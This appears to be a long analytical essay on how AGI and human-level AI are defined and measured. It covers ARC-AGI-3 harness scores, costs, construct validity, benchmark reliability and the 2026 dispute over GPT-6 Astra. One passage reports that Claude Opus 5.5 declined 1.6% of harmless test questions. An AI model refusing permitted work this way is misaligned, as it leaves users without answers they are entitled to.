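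Having more copies helps much more when work divides easily and a computer can check the parts. The best example so far is the operating system that over a thousand copies of Claude Fable 5.2 produced in eight days. AI's speed relative to people also changes quickly. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-6 Astra took about 40, so switching from Sol to Astra would nearly double the number of such tasks a fixed number of copies could attempt in a day.

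### How definitions treat speed

Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of the ten abilities they measure. They divide it into ten simple tests, and a model earns one point for each test it completes at least as fast as an average well-educated adult. GPT-5 passed three of the ten: reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-4 had passed the same three two years earlier.

A model that writes faster than anyone alive can score 3 out of 10 because writing is only one of the tests. The writing score is also capped at one point, so a model that wrote a million words a minute would score the same on that test as one that matched the average adult. Most of the other tests measure how soon a response comes rather than how fast the model writes once it starts. They include saying "hello" immediately after reading a message, naming the larger of 5.11 and 5.9, picking out the angriest of several voices,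 and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

Reasoning models often do badly at such tests because they think before they answer, and Hendrycks and colleagues count that time. A model that produces 100 tokens a second and spends 500 tokens comparing 5.11 and 5.9 needs five seconds, which is longer than most people would take. GPT-5 was also slow at handling images and sound, which several of the tests require.

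Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties, although they want evaluators to measure it across all of them. They accept that speed is partly cognitive, since someone who chooses a good strategy solves a problem sooner. But a machine's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. Under the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues, faster chips could move a model closer to AGI without changing what it knows or how it reasons.

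Omitting speed would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%, but an AI with full marks in everything else would still fall short of 100% if it were slow with a mouse. Stephen Hawking's example is a reason to doubt that this penalty makes sense. Late in life, he wrote at about a word a minute by moving a cheek muscle, and people didn't think this made him less intelligent.

Speed can determine whether an answer is useful. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards in time to avoid them. They add that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Measuring speed separately for each faculty is more informative than a single score, because it could show, for example, that a model reads quickly but is slow to recognize what is in a picture.

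### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A model can't play a game or use a computer without a harness, the software around it that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets the model save notes and carry them forward. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

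The table shows Astra's score and the cost of the whole run at four settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

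The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. In the 98.6% run, Astra beat the median human finisher on 96% of levels.

The dispute over harnesses began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so the model had access to at most about 40 pictures at a time. With both problems fixed, Sol's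 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from records of human play that the average tester would have scored 48%.

François Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

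An experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* shows why custom harnesses are a problem. Researchers built one around three of the public games, and the foundation then tested it on games the researchers hadn't seen. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one game but left it at zero on another. A high score in such a harness can reflect how well the researchers' strategy suits a particular game.

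The fairer harness depends on the purpose of the comparison. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. The Next Web notes that the widely shared comparison was 99.9% against 7.8%, which mixes scores from the two harnesses.

OpenAI's harness is better for comparing Astra with people because it lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as the human players could. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even in the standard harness, which erases that reasoning after every turn. That is a reasonable demand, but no human player had to meet it.

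Even with OpenAI's harness, people and models work under different conditions. ARC Prize says that both received identical information, but people saw a colored picture and the models received the grid as text. Few people could play from a list of 4,096 values, and text may be the easier form for a model. Testers also stopped people after 30 minutes, whereas ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human baseline number of moves on a level, however long each move takes.

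### What Astra and people cost per game

The $18,817 run covered the 55 games in the test's semi-private set, at about $342 a game. The foundation doesn't publish these games but has to send them to companies' servers to test their models. People received $115 for attempting about nine games in a session, which ARC Prize calculates as $12.78 per game before bonuses. On these figures, Astra cost about 27 times as much per game as a person.

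But Astra solved nearly every game, while people succeeded in 42% of their attempts at the public games. Each game a person solved therefore cost about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. The human cost on the 55 unpublished games could be higher or lower, because the foundation's documents disagree about their difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as much harder than the public games, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder.

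The human price is also generous, at $115 for 90 minutes, or about $77 an hour. ARC Prize says that most of this fee pays for people's time and willingness to take part, and suggests comparing the energy their brains use instead. At 20 watts, that energy costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, which would make Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. This comparison is misleading because Astra's retail price has to cover chips and staff, while the human figure leaves out the wages needed to hire a person.

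On these games, then, Astra is human-level when cost is not limited, but it can't yet match people at what they cost. Its score doesn't reflect this cost because it depends only on moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes true intelligence as solving problems efficiently with minimal resources, and *ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of moves as a proxy for all resources, including time and computing. Astra is a counterexample, since it used about half as many moves as the human baseline but cost many times as much. The foundation has a spending limit of $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs it published exceeded it.

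### Whether people should have calculators and notes

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs. In one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict how the guards would move. The human players could not run code and had nothing to write on, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for Astra and its tools together, not a comparison with people.

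Burnell and colleagues compare treating an AI system's use of tools as greater intelligence to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator. They would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. At a minimum, they want human participants to have the same tools as the AI.

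Giving people and machines the same tools is not enough if the tools do what the test is meant to measure. If an AI can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers, even if people can search too. Calculators should be banned for both sides in a test of mental arithmetic, but both should have spreadsheets in a test of accounting, because accountants use them at work and testing people without them would make the machine look better than it is.

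The hardest decision about tools is whether to let people use AI itself. Many people now use it at work, so a realistic comparison between a model and a programmer would let the programmer use that model. The model alone would then win only if the programmer made the work worse, slower or more expensive. That is a much higher standard than beating a programmer who works without AI, and it rises with every new model.

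## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in machines

A two-hour exam covers only a small part of what a lawyer or an engineer does, but employers still care about the results, with some reason. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so someone who does well on the exam will usually do well on much of the rest of the job. A model's score on the same exam supports that inference only if machine abilities are correlated in the same way. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers have in mind, and it can have this validity for people without having it for machines.

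### Why a few tests say much about a person

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that the tests all draw on one underlying factor, general intelligence or *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single weighted total of people's scores on a set of tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in those scores.

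If ten tests each correlated at 0.5 with all the others, their first principal component would account for 55% of the variance in scores. At that correlation, someone at the 98th percentile on one test will on average be near the 85th on another. If the tests were unrelated, the best guess would be the 50th.

In 1993 John Carroll arranged human abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and accumulated knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Psychologists combined his hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities.

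Psychologists still disagree about why the correlations exist. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Some think that every test uses many small mental processes and that any two tests share some of them. Others think that abilities help each other grow during childhood. People who use the tests don't need to settle this, because the correlations hold among people whatever their cause. But a language model has no human brain or childhood, so researchers have to check whether its abilities are related in the same way.

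### Correlations across AI models

AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, and the pattern is stronger than in people. Krakauer cites a study of 591 models in which a general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

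Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which could explain these figures even if AI does not have more general intelligence than people do. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a group of children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. Zhu found that release date accounted for half of the variation in the leading factor. In Krakauer's smaller sample of 19 models, the main component explained 90% of the variation, and 77% after he removed the trend over time.

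The 77% that remains is still high, but models of the same age can also differ in size, because companies sell small, cheap models alongside large ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size, which has no counterpart in human testing.

The correlations are also compatible with a very jagged profile. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 on office work, while people score 20 and 95. The two tests correlate perfectly across the models, yet every model is far above people at mathematics and far below them at office work. The correlation shows only that the models better at mathematics are also better at office work, which doesn't mean that any of them is good at it.

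A correlation across models also doesn't show how abilities are related inside one model. The same is true of people. Memory and reasoning are correlated across people, but Henry Molaison could still reason well after he lost the ability to form lasting memories. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 101 young adults did the same nine tasks on about 100 days each. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them, so having a good day at one task predicted a good day at the others less strongly than being better than other people at one task predicted being better at the others. The pattern also varied from person to person.

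A correlation can even reverse when two activities draw on the same limited resource. People with more free time may read and exercise more, but on any given evening, an hour at the gym leaves an hour less for reading. A model's abilities could trade off in a similar way if its developers have a fixed training budget and spend more of it on coding, leaving less for other skills.

Krakauer looked for such tradeoffs by subtracting the general factor from each model's five benchmark scores. Most correlations among the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24, which he interprets as specialization hidden beneath the general factor. The average is weak evidence for this, because the five scores had almost equal weights. Each model's remainders therefore had to sum to about zero, and five such remainders have an average correlation of about −0.25 even without specialization. Zhu's evidence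 is better, because several factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis somewhat better than one factor did, though only with the simpler statistical methods.

### How a score can mislead

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a model an intelligence test to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They describe the relationship between a trait and a test with a standard equation:

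*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *X* is the score on a question, *ξ* is the trait, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on the trait, *α* is a starting level and *ε* is noise. The test is fair to two groups if members with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. This property is called measurement invariance.

Vocabulary is a plausible case where this fails. People work out the meaning of many words from context, so a large vocabulary is a sign of good reasoning, and *λ* is high. Language models are trained on trillions of words, so even a weak one can define most of the dictionary, and *λ* is probably close to zero.

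Sühr and colleagues show that a model can get a human-looking result on a personality test by giving every statement the same answer, regardless of content. Such tests often pair a statement like "I am talkative" with its opposite and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the first and 2 on the second, an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks like a typical person's.

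This objection is strongest against claims about traits such as intelligence or personality. It matters less when the test is a sample of the work itself. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are real jobs, so a reader doesn't need a theory of intelligence to interpret the success rate. Burnell and colleagues want to measure cognitive abilities, but they also recommend testing a system on the actual work before anyone uses it.

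**Test questions in the training data.** According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Its training data probably included many of the earlier problems, perhaps with their solutions. Keeping a test private prevents this, but developers can still train a model on thousands of similar questions. Students also practice on old exams, but they can't work through nearly as many as a model can.

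A model can do well on a test without relying on the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2018, researchers reported that a network for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so the ruler was a good clue in the training images, but it would be useless in a patient's own snapshot. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, guards against a similar shortcut by removing or rewriting any question that a model could answer without the picture. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites a finding that results on BBQ, a test of social bias, depended more on a model's reasoning than on its bias.

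An unusual method is a problem only if it stops working when conditions change, which researchers can test by changing them. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies without any sense of number and is right every time.

A machine can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a word still knows the language. GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3 was similarly a poor measure of its competence, because the test software kept deleting its reasoning.

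### Humanity's First Exam

Even when the software works properly, a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, or fail when someone changes an irrelevant detail. Most benchmarks average over such failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures them directly, using 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

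The questions come in 136 groups of four. The versions in each group test the same skill at the same difficulty but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times without tools. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often each model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% by the 16-answer standard, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The shortfall is rarely due to lack of ability, since each model could solve at least one version in every group.

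A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get sixteen in a row right in only 61% of groups. The best models do much better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to be right four times in a row, so it fails nearly the same questions every time.

These blind spots can be very narrow. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, the 18 models in the study got one version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three versions wrong in only 11 of 324. We would expect a person who could reliably answer three of the questions to answer the fourth as well.

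These results don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Four people each answered one version from every group once, and they were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody tested whether people are consistent. If their mistakes were random, they would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time, though human mistakes probably cluster too.

The choice of questions affects both people's and models' scores. Kelly and colleagues dropped any group of questions if fewer than three of the four people solved its original question. Before this and other checks, people had scored 80.3%. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had got wrong, so the test is suited to finding blind spots, not to estimating how often models go wrong in everyday use.

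The kinds of mistakes people and models make are better evidence of whether they are alike. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. Most often the model misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. The negative correlation may be weaker on other questions, because the researchers wrote all of these to make models fail.

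Exams for people can leave out most of the easy problems because a student who can solve the hard ones can almost certainly solve the easy ones too. Examiners can't leave them out when testing a machine that solves hard problems but fails some easy ones.

Across the models in the study, those that score better on mathematical and rule-following questions generally also score better on vision questions. But giving one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, more time to reason improved its scores on the first kind of question much more than on the second. Its 16-answer score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

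Developers are closing these gaps too. Claude Fable 5.1 met the 16-answer standard in 50% of groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, met it in 74%. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. Its makers have crossed out the claim on their website that people outperform every model.

### Judging machines by human likeness

Kelly and colleagues asked four people to list the capital letters in a sentence, and three of them left one out or added one. Nobody would conclude from this that those three can't recognize a capital letter, but when a model makes the same mistake, people often take it as proof that the model doesn't understand letters at all.

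This is one form of anthropocentric bias, the error of judging a machine by how closely it resembles a person. Another is to dismiss a machine's success because it didn't succeed the way a person would. This bias is the opposite of the error that Sühr and colleagues warn about, but their argument also counts against it, because if a human test isn't calibrated for machines, a low score is as hard to interpret as a high one.

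Some failures, such as refusals, provide little information about a model's ability. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of its attempts at Humanity's First Exam, although the questions are harmless. Counting those attempts as correct would raise its 16-answer score from about 63% to 67%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which is right for measuring how far someone can rely on the model but would be wrong for measuring what it can see.

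Burnell and colleagues avoid the second form of the bias by measuring what a system accomplishes and ignoring how it does so. They expect that some human abilities will not matter in machines, and that machines will have some abilities that people lack. A test based on a list of human faculties would miss the abilities that only machines have.

There is still a good reason to treat a model's odd mistakes differently from a person's. We know from long experience that someone who miscopies a letter can still be trusted to read a contract. We have much less experience with models, so a strange error might be a slip or a sign of a larger gap, and it makes sense to investigate which. The Yale Review points out that psychologists who study babies and animals already design control experiments for this purpose. A baby can't describe what it expects to happen, so researchers measure how long it looks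 at an event that ought to surprise it.

### Whether people are a general standard

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection that would apply even if every test were valid. People are the usual example of general intelligence, but the paper argues that they are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Evolution made us good at what survival required, such as walking and recognizing objects, and we are poor at much else.

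The paper's main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player ever, so he shows how far a person can adapt to the game. Yet a program running on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and the paper concludes that humans in general are bad at it.

The example shows that people can be far from the limit of what is possible even at something they have practiced all their lives, so "human level" is not a natural ceiling. But it doesn't show that people are narrow, since Carlsen could also learn to cook, drive or keep accounts. The other example, echolocation, is even weaker evidence that people are narrow. People are much worse at it than bats, but some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues.

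In 2025, according to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that LeCun's position confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. Hassabis argued that the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains are "in fact extremely general".

With unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out any computer program by hand. If a chess program takes a billion simple steps to choose a move, someone doing one step a second could play as well as the program, taking about 32 years per move. But an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any program, including one that learns by trying every possible rule until it finds one that fits. If this is enough to be general, the laptop is general too, so Hassabis's standard doesn't identify anything special about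 people.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than another on average across all possible problems. For example, a rule might predict the last of ten coin tosses from the first nine. Each run of nine results begins two possible sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails, so across all possible sequences every rule is right exactly half the time.

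But almost all of those sequences have no pattern, and nobody needs to predict them. The problems people care about come from a highly structured world, where objects persist and causes have regular effects. A method that exploits this structure can be good at a huge range of real problems, although it gains nothing on average across all conceivable ones. The theorem rules out being good at everything, but few people who talk about AGI mean that.

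One proposal is to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that people can't. It would be measured by how quickly it learns new tasks. This definition has the advantage of not treating human abilities as the limit. But it still compares AI with people on the tasks people can do, so someone has to choose which people to compare it with and which tasks are important.

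### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Hassabis disagrees with LeCun's group partly because they have different tasks and limits in mind. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that calling a system general has no meaning until someone specifies which tasks count, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and how much time, computing and other resources the system may use. On this account, the system's generality is its average score, with each task weighted by how often it comes up.

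Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of text tasks and 60% of picture tasks, while a person succeeds at 80% and 90%. The model has the higher average if more than two thirds of the tasks involve text, and the person does if fewer do. Which of them counts as more general therefore depends on the mix of tasks chosen.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI, but this usually affects only systems already close to the pass mark. If scores run from 0% to 100% and 1% of the tasks change, the average can move by at most one percentage point. Small changes to every task are a greater risk because performance can drop suddenly, as it did on the spatial question that most models failed even though they almost always solved three similar versions.

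He also shows that no computable procedure can decide correctly, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Similarly, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. Programmers can still show that many particular programs stop, and testers can likewise gather good evidence about a particular model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Without further definition, "human-level intelligence" is what Majumdar calls it in dismissing the term, a sociological comparison, because people differ and there is no agreed set of tasks. A driving test is also a social standard, and it works because examiners have settled what a driver must do and how well. Any definition of human-level AI likewise has to specify the tasks, how to combine their results and the conditions, which covers most of what Majumdar asks for. Naming a reference human addresses his complaint that people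 differ.

His argument does create a difficulty for a milestone that is supposed to last. In the example above, the model is ahead when 70% of tasks involve text. If that share later falls to 60%, the person is ahead again, although neither has changed.

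## The dispute over whether human-level AI has arrived

In February 2026, four researchers from philosophy, linguistics and computer science argued in the journal *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. Their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), drew dozens of replies, most of them critical. In September, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made similar claims about GPT-6 Astra and met similar objections. In both disputes, many of the people who disagreed about whether the models had reached this level agreed about what the models could do.

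### The case that models have general intelligence

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to an account by the University of California's Erika Johnson, they look for both breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (doing well in each of them). They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that none is needed for clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

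Much of the essay argues that some requirements for general intelligence are unfair. A generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields, or master everything, since no person does. It also doesn't have to think as people do, because the human brain is only one possible design. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Johnson. The comparison is therefore with any one person, so a system can have serious gaps and still qualify.

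The evidence comes in three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. In February, Chen and colleagues thought that models had reached the first two tiers. The mathematical results of the following autumn are reasonable evidence that models have reached the third, although mathematicians contributed to some of them.

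We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer that they are intelligent because that best explains what they say and do. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way, and point out that we credit strangers with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for machines.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers quote several of their answers to objections:

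- Models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues grant this, but reply that an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.
- Models have no bodies. Neither, as far as we could tell, would an alien who talked to us only by radio, and we would still call it intelligent.
- Models make things up. People also have false memories and state them confidently.
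- Models need far more data than a child does. But a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed only a year.

The radio example is the most persuasive because it removes the body and leaves the conversation unchanged. The chess example is weaker. The two masters are equally good at chess, but anyone who needed a player to learn a new game by next month would choose the faster learner, who is also more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

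### Objections to the definition

The philosopher Daniel Story, replying on Daily Nous, wrote that the definition seems to shift. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the ability to do "almost all" the cognitive tasks humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric bias to require tasks that involve a body. Controlling one's movements is arguably a cognitive ability, so an alien that communicates by radio might be intelligent without meeting their definition. They could answer that "almost all" allows such exceptions, but they would then have to say which tasks a system may fail.

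Will Conner, another commenter, suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. Models in February didn't do this, and Chen and colleagues agree that the models act only when a user gives them a task. They disagree with Conner only about whether this matters. Conner thinks examples like the alien show at most that something is intelligent, which may be less than being *generally* intelligent.

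In the best-known reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. The paper is the long version of a response they published in *Nature*. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that others then weakened it, some by equating it with high benchmark scores and some with doing a large share of paid work.

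This history is oversimplified. Gubrud's 1997 definition already required AGI to be able to take over human work, so the economic version is at least as old as the one they defend. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" is not a particularly weak standard either. The charge is stronger against the evidence that Chen and colleagues accept, because Olympiad medals and a passed Turing test show success on tasks people chose in advance, while their definition covers far more tasks.

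### Objections to the evidence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dispute claims about what models can do. They cite studies from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, and an estimate that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They argue that models struggle with long projects, and that the open mathematical problems AI had solved by then were often obscure and could be solved by quickly recombining known methods.

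Some of this is now out of date. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the least obscure open problems in mathematics, and the 2023 studies describe models that are several generations old. The productivity estimate is also weak evidence about intelligence, because firms can take years to make use of a new technology.

Another of their examples, an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, has held up better. Models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently. GPT-6.2 Astra's high hallucination rate suggests that models are still overconfident.

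### Whether good answers are evidence of intelligence

Some critics think even flawless performance wouldn't show that a machine is intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, imagines an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible message. A machine that looked up its replies in this table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

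No such table could exist, because there are more than 10⁷¹⁵ possible messages of 500 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, and the visible universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example shows that a system can produce good output without being intelligent. This is logically correct, but if the only clearly unintelligent system that could give all the right answers is impossible to build, the right answers are still strong evidence of intelligence in any system that does exist. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

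His better argument is that we should take into account everything we know about how a machine came to produce its answers. A glance is enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, unless you know that someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, so a humanlike sentence from a model is weaker evidence of a humanlike mind than the same sentence from a person. This argument is weaker when the model produces a proof that no human had found.

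In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how the mind works, and our concept of intelligence comes from people. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token. Vannacci thinks this already explains the models' behavior, so there is no need to invoke intelligence. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

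No machine could meet this standard if its builders understood it well enough. People would fail it too if neuroscientists fully understood the brain, unless we exempt them because the concept comes from them. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't tell us how it predicts them. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, had already argued that calling models "just next-token predictors" doesn't by itself show that they lack real cognition.

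### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created.

He was more tentative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI's arrival, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

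On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that Huang had announced AGI twice before. In March he defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test he didn't mention in September.

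The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test. It assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Other tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, require a body.

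The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the achievements of other models. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra had only formalized and checked the proof. If AGI has to be one system, this result counts as the internal model's achievement, not Astra's.

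ARC Prize, whose test Brockman had cited, called Astra a step change, but its cofounder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. He is probably right, since even the later GPT-6.2 Astra gets some very easy picture questions wrong. But Chen and colleagues would say these errors show only that Astra isn't perfect.

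The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI was nowhere near the standard of a well-educated adult. He had asked a model to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. That model was GPT-5.6, not Astra, whose biggest advance was in using a computer. Roytburg also illustrates the standard with Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, one of which is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adult could do that, so the task instead requires AI to match some of the best people in the world.

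In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester complained about the same shift and declared that AGI was here. Its 2025 definition requires software that acts autonomously across domains. The consultancy says Astra has reached the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI, but that stage requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision, so a system could reach it without being autonomous or general.

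### Five verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

The table applies five definitions to Astra and names the choice that decides each verdict.

| Definition | Is Astra there? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad and deep ability comparable to an individual human's | Yes | Combination rule: no single gap disqualifies a system |
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI": at least the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Unclear | Task set: probably yes if most tasks are short, probably no if most are projects lasting days |
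| ARC Prize: can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | Not shown | Task set: Astra learned small games efficiently, but "any skill" covers far more |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No | Task set: it includes physical jobs and loosely specified office work |
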